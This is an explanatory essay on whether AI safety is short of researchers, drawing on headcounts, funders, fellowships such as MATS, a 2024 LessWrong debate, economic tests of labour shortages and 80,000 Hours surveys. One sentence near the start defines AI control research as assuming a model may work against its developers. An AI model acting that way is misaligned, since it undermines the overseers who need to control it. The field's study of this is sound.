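# Is AI safety short of good researchers? Selective hiring, the tenfold case and the problem of picking talent

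## Who works on AI safety, and what is the dispute about hiring?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. The profession is new. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, puts the number of full-time workers at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Employers in the field say they are short of people, but they reject most applicants, and some applicants conclude that the shortage cannot be real. In late 2024, commenters on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use, debated this and raised most of the points still in dispute.

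### The work

Technical researchers study AI systems themselves. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal computations represent. Others build evaluations ("evals"), which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. AI control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, and look for monitoring and restrictions that would still work if it were. Agent foundations, an older theoretical branch, uses mathematics to study how goal-directed systems behave in general. Most technical staff now experiment on large language models. They train or prompt a model, measure what it does, try to break its safeguards and write up the results.

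In *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, Miles Brundage describes AI policy work as mostly reading, writing and commenting on other people's drafts. Before he became a manager, he spent more of his time studying one topic in depth and leading a project from start to finish, typically over some months. Afterwards, meetings took up a disproportionate share of his time. Anyone in the field who is good enough to supervise newcomers faces the same trade-off between managing and working on their own projects.

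Research can also go longer without a visible result than the field's other jobs. *Many kinds of work one could do to make AI go better* distinguishes research from organising, setting policy and shaping opinion, and associates it with a willingness to spend months understanding something before it is clear the effort will be useful.

### How many people, and where

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's, from September 2025. He searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the full-time-equivalent staff of each (two half-time posts make one). His technical list has 70 organisations, of which he counts 68 as active, with about 620 staff. His second list has 45 governance, policy and advocacy organisations with 489 staff. He had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical people for 2022. The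 curve he fitted to technical staff numbers since 2010 rises by 21% a year.

The table gives some of the larger entries on his technical list.

| Kind of employer | Examples, with McAleese's estimate of technical safety staff |
|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5 |
| Start-ups | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
| Non-profits | METR 31, FAR.AI 15, Redwood Research 10 |
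| Universities | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Bau's interpretability group 12, MIT Algorithmic Alignment Group 10 |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

On these figures, the four large companies employ about one technical safety researcher in seven, and the British government's institute is the biggest single employer. The European AI Office is first on the non-technical list with 50, followed by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, with 40.

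These numbers are rough, with errors in both directions. An academic who works on technical safety objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. That leaves out researchers who do the same work under another name, along with many Chinese institutes and the "responsible AI" programmes at American universities. The academic expected the undercounting to outweigh any overcounting. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, said that McAleese had overcounted the centre's researchers, listing 25 people when perhaps a quarter of them did specifically relevant work.

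The lists also have smaller oddities. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears on the technical list twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The policy list includes OpenAI and DeepMind but omits Anthropic. The technical list also counts 38 staff at MATS and Constellation, which mainly train and house researchers.

McAleese's total of about 1,100 people in the field, technical and non-technical together, seems too low, or at least people seem to define the field very differently. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. Even allowing for some months of growth between the two figures, it is hard to believe that nine in ten of the field's workers took one organisation's courses.

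A more serious gap for the hiring dispute is that a headcount doesn't distinguish people in their first research job from senior researchers, meaning those who can choose research questions and supervise others without close oversight. Nobody seems to have published a count of senior researchers, the group employers mostly have in mind when they complain of a shortage.

### Who pays

AI companies pay their own safety staff, and governments fund their own institutes. Much of the remaining work depends on philanthropy. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Longview Philanthropy is another. Two smaller funds often come up in arguments about hiring, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many of its grants to individuals. Many of the donors and early researchers came from effective altruism, a movement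 that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. AI companies can offer millions of dollars to the people they most want, which non-profits funded by philanthropy cannot match.

### How people get in

A common route into AI safety starts with a course or a university group, then a fellowship, then a first job. The course teaches the main arguments and some of the technical literature, usually in discussion groups and alongside other work or study.

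A fellowship is a programme lasting several months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. The best known is MATS, which began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Typically, the organisers screen applicants, and mentors, most of whom hold research jobs elsewhere, choose whom to supervise. The fellow gets a stipend, a desk and some computing budget, works on a single project, and meets the mentor regularly. The project should produce a paper or something close to one. The fellow leaves with evidence of ability that a degree or an industry job would not have supplied, and with a mentor who can vouch for it. The mentor has also seen how a possible colleague works.

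Fellowships outside technical research follow a similar plan. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy runs a three-month programme for people who want policy roles, and the Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists and supports them in professional newsrooms. But Kairos and Constellation, which both help people enter the field, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 others. The estimated number of research fellows is more than three times McAleese's count of technical staff.

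Not everyone who finishes a fellowship finds an employer. In one tally of MATS alumni, 49% were working or interning on alignment, which concerns what AI systems aim at, or control, which concerns containing them. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. A list of organisations, like McAleese's, will leave out most of these independent researchers, who usually live on grants.

How much these programmes enlarge the field is uncertain. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific project of this kind among the most important factors in their choice of career path. But the survey covered only people who had entered the field, and it cannot show what they would have done without these projects. 80,000 Hours, which reports the result, also runs such programmes.

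Advice to newcomers has changed quickly. In June 2022 *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* urged young people in effective altruism to try technical research, arguing that the path was extremely neglected. By May 2023 its author thought most of them should try governance instead, because policy now looked more tractable and alignment research less so. The author made an exception for people with "outlier alignment research talent", and the argument on LessWrong a year and a half later was largely about such people.

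### The exchange of late 2024

The dispute began with a short post arguing that AI research, policy and jobs at effective altruist organisations all work like normal careers, in which newcomers spend several years building a résumé and then have to painstakingly convince someone that they are worth paying. The writer concluded that these careers are not an unusually effective way to do good and that the fields are not short of people. The writer presumably assumed, without saying so, that an employer in real need would lower the bar or train people on the job.

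Several replies disputed the premise. One commenter said that many people had gone through MATS and then joined or founded safety organisations without earlier experience resembling safety research, and that some had little background in machine learning. Others had moved straight from industry into operations or software work. The commenter thought policy might be the easiest branch to enter, because one sufficiently good piece of writing demonstrates competence, but acknowledged that this applied mainly to people starting something of their own. Another participant conceded that government posts reward years of experience, but pointed to programmes that look for AI experts with no policy background. These are all anecdotes about people who succeeded. They show that a long apprenticeship is not always necessary, but not how many capable people tried and gave up.

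In a different reply, a commenter did not dispute the premise but denied that the conclusion followed: "Hiring being highly selective does not imply things aren't constrained on people." The commenter added that getting ten times as many people as good as the top 20 safety researchers would make a huge difference. Twenty people are about 3% of the technical staff that McAleese later counted. So the claim is about having some 200 researchers of that quality, and it could be true even if employers had no use for the next thousand ordinary applicants. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on*, a discussion of a survey of effective altruist organisations, makes the same point, that hiring can hold an organisation back even while it keeps a high bar for each hire.

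In a counter-reply, a commenter agreed that such people would be valuable but asked how to find them, since nobody knows ahead of time who the top 20 will be. The field therefore has to try many people out, which the commenter saw as the main obstacle to getting more of them. The commenter wrote that people currently get a year or two to prove themselves, but that historically it had taken more like five years for someone to emerge as one of the top 20, and the true figure might be nearer ten. The commenter called the lack of longer funding "mostly a money thing." The commenter offered no data for either figure and expected the other side to dispute them.

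The defender then narrowed the claim about people, saying only that labour was probably the most important input to the field's current production function (in economics, the relation between what goes into an activity and what comes out). The defender allowed that there might be better ways of doing things. The critic replied that labour was short because funding was short. The critic did not think the field would change dramatically if MATS grew tenfold overnight and its next cohort had 1,000 people, but thought it would if the budgets of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund grew tenfold.

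The comparison is imperfect because a tenfold MATS would bring in many more people of the usual range of ability, whereas the original claim was about ten times as many people at the very top. Someone can believe that ten times as many top people would transform the field and still believe that a tenfold MATS would not.

Another participant agreed that the funds should have larger budgets, especially if they also hired more grantmakers and spread their decisions more widely, but disagreed about the cause. This participant thought funders concerned with AI risk probably had plenty of money set aside already but seemed unable or unwilling to spend it fast enough.

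In a side argument, one commenter reasoned that if recruiters turn away good candidates who lack an impressive résumé, more careful assessment would relieve the shortage, and that such assessment costs money. The commenter suggested paid work trials of one or two months, on the theory that good work is easier to recognise than to produce, and checking personal references, which in their experience recruiters rarely do. The response was that poor recruiting does cause problems, but that money does not easily fix them.

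Late in the thread, one commenter objected to the word "constrained". In a factory where everything has to pass through the slowest machine, that machine sets a hard limit on output, whereas in AI safety, adding either money or people gets more work done. The commenter argued that people who call the field constrained on talent probably mean only that a little more talent would add more than a little more of anything else, and that funders who already balance money and talent should have brought those gains close together. Another commenter answered that the factory and the field differ only in degree, and that the same mathematics covers both.

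The participants did not agree on what would count as a shortage of people, or on whether a high rejection rate is evidence against one. They all assumed that the top 20 contribute far more than the rest, but nobody said how much more, or how soon such people can be recognised. It also remained unclear whether a much larger intake would include more of them, and whether funders lack the money to find out or have it but cannot spend it well.

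## What would it mean for people to be the binding constraint?

The LessWrong commenter who disliked the word "constrained" had a point, because people use it for two different claims. One is that researchers are a hard limit on AI safety, so extra money achieves nothing until there are more of them. The weaker claim is that spending a little more on getting researchers would raise output more than spending the same amount on anything else, though other spending would still help.

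### Hard limits and shadow prices

Suppose everything a factory makes has to pass through three machines, which can handle 60, 80 and 100 items an hour. The factory can make 60 items an hour. Raising the slowest machine's capacity to 61 raises output to 61, while improving either of the others changes nothing. The shadow price of a limit is how much relaxing it by one unit would raise the best achievable output. Here it is one item for the slowest machine and zero for the other two, so the owner should pay up to the value of one item an hour for another unit of capacity on the slowest machine and nothing for more capacity on the others.

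A shadow price holds only near the starting point. Once the slow machine reaches 80 items an hour, the next machine is just as slow, and speeding up only the first adds no output. For the same reason, a good estimate of what one more researcher would add to a field is a poor guide to what a thousand more would add.

The commenter doubted that talent has a much higher return than money in AI safety, because sensible funders should already have brought the two returns close together. A second commenter replied with an idea from convex optimisation, a branch of the mathematics of finding the best option under limits. Each limit has a shadow price, also called a "dual variable". Only one of these is above zero in the factory, but they may all be positive in a research field, and the largest still marks the limit most worth relaxing. The second commenter added that in practice a few limits often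 matter much more than the rest.

The reply is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't address the argument about funders, which depends on whether they can buy more of whatever is scarce.

### A worked example

Suppose a field has 100 junior researchers (L) and 10 senior ones (S), and its output is L^0.6 × S^0.4. The numbers are invented, and the formula is a standard textbook one (a Cobb–Douglas function), not an estimate of how AI safety research works. With these exponents, 1% more juniors raises output by about 0.6%, and 1% more seniors raises it by about 0.4%.

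| Staff | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 juniors, 10 seniors | 39.8 | |
| 200 juniors, 10 seniors | 60.3 | +52% |
| 100 juniors, 20 seniors | 52.5 | +32% |
| 101 juniors, 10 seniors | 40.0 | +0.6% |
| 100 juniors, 11 seniors | 41.4 | +3.9% |

Doubling the juniors helps more than doubling the seniors, but it takes 100 new people instead of 10, and each added senior helps more than each added junior. The marginal product of an input is the extra output per unit from a very small increase in that input alone. It is 0.6 × output ÷ L, or 0.24, for juniors and 0.4 × output ÷ S, or 1.59, for seniors, which is 6.7 times as much. (For one whole extra person the ratio is about 6.5, because returns diminish slightly even over a single hire.) So it can be true both that labour, most of it junior, matters most to this field and that seniors are what it lacks.

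Neither of them identifies the binding constraint, because that also depends on cost. Suppose a senior costs as much as three juniors. Three more juniors would add about 0.7 to output and one more senior about 1.5, so seniors are the binding constraint. But if a senior costs 6.7 times as much as a junior, a little more money adds the same output whether it is spent on seniors or juniors. Neither kind of researcher is the binding constraint in that case, although a senior still adds 6.7 times as much as a junior.

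The first commenter expects funders to have brought the field to roughly that second position. If a senior costs three times as much as a junior, funders could get there on the same total budget by moving to 78 juniors and about 17 seniors, which would raise output by about 7%. But the field would need seven more seniors. If it has only ten and training another takes years, the gap will remain even if funders spend sensibly. Another senior would then be worth 6.7 junior salaries a year and cost three. The difference, 3.7 junior salaries a year, is the shadow price of the limit on seniors, and a funder should be willing to spend up to that much on finding or training one.

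Funders would also have to know these marginal products, which nobody measures well in research. Their good sense is therefore a reason to doubt that marginal products differ greatly between inputs that money readily buys, such as computing time, but a much weaker reason to doubt that senior researchers are scarce.

The formula also assumes that juniors can always partly replace seniors. If each senior could supervise ten juniors, and unsupervised juniors produced nothing, the 101st junior would add nothing and the field would behave like the factory. How close AI safety comes to that depends on how scarce supervision is.

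### Three economic tests

In an ordinary market, employers who valued seniors at 6.7 times a junior's salary but paid them three times that salary would bid up senior pay until the gap closed. This is why economists usually look at pay to tell whether there is a shortage.

*The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel* (Blank and Stigler, 1957) tested the claim that the United States was short of engineers, and distinguished three meanings of "shortage". The first is having too few engineers to meet a social goal, such as fighting a major war in a particular manner. The second is that employers want more engineers at the going salary than they can get, which a free market corrects by raising the salary. The third, which Blank and Stigler preferred, is that the number of available workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at recent salaries. Pay should then rise relative to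 pay in other occupations, and employers should give some of the work to lower-paid, less trained people.

By this test, engineers had become more plentiful. Between 1929 and 1951, their salaries fell by 40% relative to the incomes of physicians and by 16% relative to those of dentists. Their earnings also fell by about a third relative to those of the average wage or salary earner between 1929 and the early 1950s. Their position improved slightly after the Korean War began, but Blank and Stigler found no evidence of a substantial shortage.

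In *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, a working paper for NASA's economic research programme, Folk (1968) agreed with critics that this answered a question few people were asking. The complaints had begun only after the Korean War, so a decline since 1929 had little to do with them. Later figures showed that engineers' pay had begun to rise around the time of the war compared with wage earners in general, though not clearly compared with other professions. Folk concluded that there had been a shortage in Blank and Stigler's own sense from 1953 into the 1960s, and thought they had "simply published too soon". Aeronautical and electrical engineers were persistently scarce, while civil, chemical and mining engineers were fairly plentiful. A test for a shortage of AI safety researchers could go wrong in the same way if it averaged over too many years or over specialties with different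 markets.

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, had another explanation for persistent vacancies. Employers take time to notice that they cannot fill posts and to raise their offers. If demand keeps growing in the meantime, pay keeps rising but never catches up. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked this out for many related occupations at once. For a single occupation the mathematics is short. Let X be the number of vacancies, and suppose that pay rises at a rate of k × X. Let e be the number of extra workers employers want each year at unchanged pay, and let m be the number of vacancies that disappear when pay rises by one unit. The change in vacancies is then

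dX/dt = e − m × k × X

and vacancies settle at e ÷ (m × k), while pay rises by e ÷ m a year.

Suppose employers want 100 more people each year, every $1,000 added to the salary closes 10 vacancies, and employers raise pay by $200 a year for each vacancy they have. Vacancies then climb towards 50, and pay eventually rises by $10,000 a year while staying $5,000 below the level that would fill every post. If employers react half as fast, pay eventually rises at the same yearly rate, but vacancies climb towards 100 and pay lags by $10,000. So vacancies can persist for years in a free market, and it would help if employers raised pay sooner. This pattern could plausibly describe a young field in which demand rises every year.

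*Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* (Butz, Bloom and colleagues, 2003), written for the RAND research institute, gives five reasons people might call a country's output of scientists too low: it has fallen, rival countries are gaining ground, more people would like to become scientists than do, the country needs more of them, or employers want more than they can hire. The paper argues that only the last kind of shortage tends to correct itself, because employers raise pay and more students then choose science. A national need can go unmet indefinitely if nobody offers the jobs and salaries to meet it.

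They then looked at earnings and unemployment. People with professional degrees, such as doctors and lawyers, earned more than people with doctorates at nearly every age. Unemployment among chemists and among recent doctorates in mathematics and biomedicine rose or levelled off in the 1990s, while the national rate fell. Neither pattern suggested a shortage. But the earnings data were weak because they covered all doctorates, not just those in science, and only a single period, so they couldn't show whether scientists' relative pay was rising.

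### How past claims of a shortage fared

Employers and officials in the United States have often warned of a shortage of scientists. The fullest account is Michael Teitelbaum's book *Falling Behind?* (2014), which examines five episodes of alarm since the Second World War, according to its publisher, Princeton University Press. Inside Higher Ed reported that Teitelbaum called claims of a general shortage self-serving and "inconsistent with nearly all available evidence". The review in Physics Today highlighted his finding that booms and busts in the number of new scientists often followed rises and cuts in government funding. If so, many of those who entered during a boom started looking for work after the funding cuts.

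Forecasts of how many engineers would be needed were also poor. Around 1949 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that the country would employ 450,000 engineers in 1960, but Blank and Stigler pointed out that, on a comparable count, the country already had about 475,000 in 1950. In the 1960s the Bureau projected a deficit of 267,000 engineers by 1970. Folk thought a gap of that size was very unlikely to appear as unfilled posts, because even a few vacancies would lead employers to bid harder for engineers. Folk thought it more likely that some employers would manage with fewer engineers than they wanted.

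An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking describes a 1986 study, which it traces to the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds basic research. According to the essay, employers were worried about how much they would have to pay scientists, and the study was more about wages than talent. The account is hostile, but it fits Teitelbaum's suspicion that people who announce shortages often stand to gain from a larger supply.

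This record is a good reason to distrust employers' claims that a whole profession is short of people, but a weaker reason to doubt narrower claims. Folk found a real shortage of electrical engineers, and an opinion piece in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, dismissed the general alarm but acknowledged some evidence of shortages in certain fields. The LessWrong claim about the top 20 researchers is narrower still. It resembles what Folk called a "limited pool of ability", meaning too few extremely able people to do the work that seems worth doing. Folk doubted that the United States had too few bright people in general. He observed that many able students did not aspire to be scientists, so the number of scientists depended on motivation as well as ability.

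The history also concerns whether market demand for scientists exceeded supply. But many people who say AI safety needs more researchers mean that the world would be safer with more of them. Blank and Stigler set such claims aside because people disagreed about the goal. These claims can't be refuted with pay data.

If funders do decide to draw people in, they could harm those people by ending their support too soon. Butz and colleagues warned that, because training takes so long, a government has to keep up its support for at least eight to ten years before the people who responded can begin to benefit. The lag is shorter in AI safety, where fellowships take months, but a newcomer takes much longer to become a senior researcher.

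### Pay and vacancies in AI safety

Nobody seems to publish the yearly figures on AI safety pay and vacancies that these tests require. A proper test would track offers for comparable jobs over several years, separate junior from senior posts, and compare the offers with what the same people could earn in other machine learning work. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports only rough conclusions.

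There doesn't seem to be a shortage at entry level. McAleese's headcount and growth rate imply about 130 additional technical posts in a year, while Kairos and Constellation expect programmes to train roughly 2,000 research fellows in 2026. The comparison is crude because some fellows study governance, some may do more than one fellowship, McAleese probably missed many posts, and net growth leaves out vacancies that arise when people quit. But he would have to be wrong by a very large factor for employers to run out of newcomers who have finished a fellowship.

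Some of the MATS alumni who do alignment research independently may also be underemployed, though others surely prefer to work alone. Butz and colleagues suggested that a long run of temporary research posts could be a sign of underemployment among scientists, and living from grant to grant could be one too.

The size of AI companies' offers suggests that the machine learning researchers they most want are very hard to find. But the offers are weak evidence of how much safety research loses by not having one more of these researchers, because the companies also want them to build AI systems. Safety employers still have to compete with those offers whenever a researcher's skills suit both kinds of work.

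The most useful number would be the ratio of senior to junior pay. Blank and Stigler's figures for research scientists and engineers show that between 1950 and 1955 average salaries rose by 41% for new graduates and 38% for people with about ten years' experience, compared with 32% for manufacturing workers. The pressure on pay was, if anything, slightly greater for new graduates. The complaint in AI safety implies that senior pay should be rising faster than junior pay. If that isn't happening at employers who are free to set their own salaries, the case for a shortage of senior researchers is weaker than people in the field assume.

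Job advertisements are weak evidence of a shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that employers can have vacancies without one. Some vacancies only replace people who have left, and an organisation can keep an advertisement open for a year in case someone exceptional applies. *Occupational Labor Shortages* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a sustained excess of demand over supply at a particular wage, in particular working conditions and in a particular place. To meet that definition, a safety organisation would need to show that it had kept recruiting at a stated salary and still could not find enough people it was willing to hire.

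### Why non-profit pay is a poor guide

Barnow and colleagues also note that shortages are more common in markets where governments set pay or restrict entry. Folk had described one version, the controlled-price shortage, in which employers cannot or will not pay the market salary. American high schools paid all their teachers on a single scale, so they could not raise the pay of mathematics teachers alone. As industry's demand for people with mathematical training grew, schools lost them, and unqualified teachers taught a substantial part of the mathematics classes. The shortage did not show up in the schools' pay scales.

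Non-profits may be in a similar position if they keep senior salaries within a range that colleagues and donors find acceptable. Their staff often care about the cause and accept less than they could earn elsewhere, so modest pay doesn't necessarily mean that good candidates are plentiful. More fundamentally, salaries at a non-profit research group reflect donors' budgets more than the value of another researcher. A company can pay a researcher up to the revenue their work will bring in, but a non-profit group usually has little or nothing to sell, so what it can pay depends on what its donors will give, however much good the research would do.

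Blank and Stigler trusted their pay data partly because engineers could choose among many employers, the largest of which, outside government, had about 2% of them. In AI safety, the largest employer on McAleese's technical list has about 8% of the staff, and many non-profits rely on the same few funders. Blank and Stigler also considered whether one customer, the US Air Force, might hold down pay, because it kept the right to review its contractors' salaries. They saw no sign that it used this power vigorously. If it did, they reasoned, its contractors would be short of engineers while other firms were not, and the limit on salaries would largely explain why the contractors advertised so much. It's unclear whether large donors discourage high salaries in AI safety, but if they do, non-profits might similarly advertise for months while companies hire.

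If the number of senior researchers cannot grow quickly, new donor money may mostly raise their pay. Engineering gives some reason to expect slow growth. Engineers' relative pay rose for about a decade, but Folk found that a smaller share of new male college students chose engineering in 1964 than in earlier years.

Rising senior pay at non-profits would therefore be fair evidence that seniors are scarce relative to donors' budgets, though flat pay would show very little. Another approach is to ask employers how much money a hire is worth to them, as in the survey of effective altruist organisations. The answers are in effect guesses at a shadow price, and many were high. But respondents don't have to pay the figure they name, and an organisation that values another senior researcher at several times the salary should at least have tried offering more.

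## Can employers reject most applicants and still be short of people?

An employer can reject most applicants and still be short of people if few of the applicants are the kind it needs. Suppose a research organisation with plenty of money advertises posts and gets 400 applications. Three of the applicants could do good research without supervision. Another 40 would be useful under supervision, but the senior staff have time to supervise only two. The remaining 357 would take up more of their colleagues' time than their work is worth. The organisation hires the three independent researchers and the best two of the 40, and rejects the other 395 applicants, almost 99% of the total. It would still hire 20 more independent researchers if they applied.

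If 400 more people apply, in the same mix, the organisation finds six independent researchers, still supervises two others, and hires eight people. It is then slightly more selective and better staffed. If the extra 400 all need supervision, it still hires five people and rejects 795. Alternatively, one of the independent researchers might agree to manage two more of the original 40. The organisation would then hire seven people but lose part of that researcher's own output.

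The numbers are invented, but they show how both sides of the LessWrong argument could be describing the same hiring round accurately. In the original version, the organisation rejected 38 people who rightly thought they were good enough to do useful work, and it still couldn't find the researchers it needed.

### Why an employer might turn useful people away

After 80,000 Hours surveyed effective altruist organisations in 2018, critics asked why employers that put such high values on their staff hired so few people. 80,000 Hours replied with a list of possible reasons, and commenters added to it.

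Some jobs have a minimum standard that very few people meet. One commenter thought that organisations would hire nearly anyone ready to run a research group or an operations team, because such people add little to their managers' workload. More people could do junior jobs well, but each new hire needs a manager, and even an employee who did nothing but train junior staff could not manage dozens at once.

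Organisations may also limit how fast they grow. Most of those in the survey had fewer than 30 staff, and 80,000 Hours had followed advice to hire slowly. If an organisation of 25 people decides to grow by at most 20% a year, it has five places to fill, and the sixth-best applicant misses out however good they are. The organisation would gain a lot from finding a better applicant for one of those places, but nothing from having more applicants of the same quality.

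A bad hire can do more harm than a good one does good. According to 80,000 Hours, one disgruntled employee can demoralise a team and temporarily undo the work of several good hires. If a good hire adds one unit of output and a bad one destroys three, an employer should reject anybody with less than a 75% chance of working out, including many who would probably have been fine.

Many organisations also don't trust new staff with important tasks until they have had a substantial period of training, because even a capable person can make a serious mistake through inexperience. Some applicants have the ability but can't yet show it. A few of the 357 applicants who looked hopeless in the example might be independent researchers who haven't published anything.

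80,000 Hours also pointed out that hiring takes time senior managers could spend on other work. If an organisation spends $1 million a year and does $10 million worth of good, a new employee who adds another $1 million worth is a good investment but raises the total by only 10%. The managers may have a better use for the months that hiring takes.

Only some of these reasons amount to a shortage of people. An employer is short of people if few applicants meet its high standard. If its growth is capped or it lacks managers, the shortage is of absorptive capacity, meaning the number of newcomers that existing organisations can supervise and use well in a given time. If able people cannot prove their ability, the employer mainly lacks information about them. An employer could have all of these problems at once, and would probably describe them all as difficulty in hiring.

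### The surveys behind the claim

The idea that AI safety is talent-constrained, or limited more by a lack of suitable people than by a lack of money, is older than the surveys that made it famous. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a critical blog post by agent18, traces it to a 2015 article in which 80,000 Hours urged readers to think about talent gaps instead of funding gaps. The article gave AI safety as one example of a field where donors were ready to give more but thought there were too few suitable people to fund. A first, small survey followed in August 2016. *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (80,000 Hours, 2017) reports that 10 of the 16 organisations surveyed wanted to hire generalist researchers.

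The figures that people still quote come from two later surveys. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) surveyed people at a leaders' meeting in Oakland, California, and then emailed organisations that had not attended. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) used much the same method.

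| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 38 | 37 |
| Response rate | 86% | about two-thirds |
| "Talent constrained", average on a 0–4 scale | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| "Funding constrained", average on the same scale | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Median value of keeping a recent senior hire | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Median value of keeping a recent junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 |

(The 2018 write-up gives the 2017 scores as 2.6 and 1.1, without explaining the change.)

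The dollar values come from an unusual question in the 2018 survey. Respondents estimated how much money their organisation would need to receive today to be indifferent about a typical recent hire having to stop working, for it or for anyone else, for the next three years. A tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and another tenth at $20 million or more.

Respondents to the 2017 survey also estimated how much more good an organisation would do over three years with twice the funding, or with an applicant pool twice as good. The average estimates were 36% for the funding and 48% for the applicants. Weighted by the organisations' budgets, they were 28% and 49%, which suggests that the larger organisations felt the lack of people more. Only 18 people answered, and the comparison doesn't show whether money or people was the main limit, because nobody knows what it would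 cost to double the quality of an applicant pool.

80,000 Hours also asked leaders in 2017 how they might spend more on attracting people, and whether they would raise salaries. One guessed that a 50% rise in salaries would improve hiring by about 10% and increase total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need a rise too. Others worried about resentment among colleagues or about how high pay would look to donors. The leaders also disagreed about what kind of shortage they had. One said of qualified people that "They just don't really exist." Another thought there was no shortage of people who could eventually do the work, and that the difficulty was in coming to trust and train them.

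The surveys are weaker evidence about AI safety than people later assumed. In 2018 only five of the 37 respondents worked at AI companies or specialised AI research groups, namely DeepMind, OpenAI, AI Impacts, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Many of the others promoted effective altruism or worked on animal welfare or global poverty. One question was directly about AI safety. Respondents were asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The 18 who answered gave a median of $2.5 million. 80,000 Hours warned that this figure was hard to interpret, because it depended on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

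The survey team acknowledged other weaknesses. Respondents answered difficult questions quickly, and in 2017 many of them gave 1/x instead of x for one of the harder questions. Some respondents in 2018 had probably read the previous year's results, which may have influenced their answers.

### Valuing the last hire and the next one

80,000 Hours later said it had little confidence in the dollar figures and advised readers not to change their views much because of them. Its main explanation was that the question was about people already hired who had turned out well. Their employers had already paid to find and train them. Hiring someone new would mean paying those costs again and risking that the person would not work out.

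A calculation shows how much this can matter. Take the 2018 median of $450,000 for a junior hire who has worked out, and invent the rest. Suppose that half of new hires work out, that a failure does $100,000 of damage, and that searching and training take up senior time worth $150,000. The expected value of starting a search is then

0.5 × $450,000 − 0.5 × $100,000 − $150,000 = $25,000.

The organisation would give up $450,000 to keep its current employee, but gains almost nothing from looking for another. If better applicants raised the success rate from 50% to 70%, a search would be worth $135,000. So an employer can hire rarely and still care a lot about who applies.

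80,000 Hours thought that some of the true adjustments were modest. One of its staff estimated that hiring someone takes about a month of senior time. If that month is worth five months of a junior employee's time, hiring takes about 14% off the value of a junior hire over three years. A critic with recruiting experience replied that this estimate was too low, since most of the work of training someone and learning to trust them comes after the offer. The critic thought that anyone choosing between such a job and donating from a well-paid career should use the lower figure for a future hire, which nobody had collected.

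Other commenters accepted the explanation but thought it undermined the slogan. They pointed out that organisations were calling themselves constrained by talent while turning away talented people they could not use. An organisation that could not use more money, they argued, would be strange to call itself constrained by funding. They thought a lack of hiring capacity was a more accurate description. 80,000 Hours conceded part of this. The person who wrote the survey question said its framing had probably been a mistake, and in April 2019 the organisation added a note to both surveys saying that naming particular skills was more useful than talking about talent constraints in general.

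The critics seem right about junior posts, but a lack of hiring capacity is often a lack of people. In 2018, management and operations were the skills that respondents most often said their own organisations would need, with 20 votes each. An organisation that can't take on juniors because it has nobody to manage them is short of managers, though it would be misleading to tell a recent graduate that it is short of people.

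### How selective the field has become

MATS has become much harder to get into. One of the people behind the programme said in an online debate that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Of those who finished every stage of the 2025 application, about 7% got in. There were 98 fellows that summer, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, so roughly 2,300 people must have begun an application.

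The rate may since have risen a little. In December 2025, an unsuccessful applicant wrote in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) that they had heard it was 8% for the latest cohort, though this is hearsay. MATS has also been adding places. Its *Summer 2026* page announced 120 fellows, the most so far, and in 2026 it began running three fellowships a year.

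Other fellowships are about as hard to get into. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship* reports a rate of roughly 3.5% for its organisers' own fellowship and describes rates under 5% as very common. But selectivity may not be rising everywhere. One organiser guessed that acceptance rates had stayed about the same for two years because places had grown with interest. The organiser's example was Pivotal, a research fellowship that went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

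A field-builder who reviewed AI safety hiring in spring 2026 reported that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many also take fewer people than they have room for. At least a few policy fellowships do the same. The reviewer relied on unpublished research, so it isn't possible to say how many places stay empty. If the pattern is real, a lack of places or money presumably isn't why programmes with empty places turn people away. Either no remaining applicant met their standard or no mentor wanted to work with those who did.

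MATS also turns away would-be mentors. It accepted all of them in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. The programme's size may be limited by a shortage of mentors MATS considers good enough, but not simply by a shortage of people willing to supervise.

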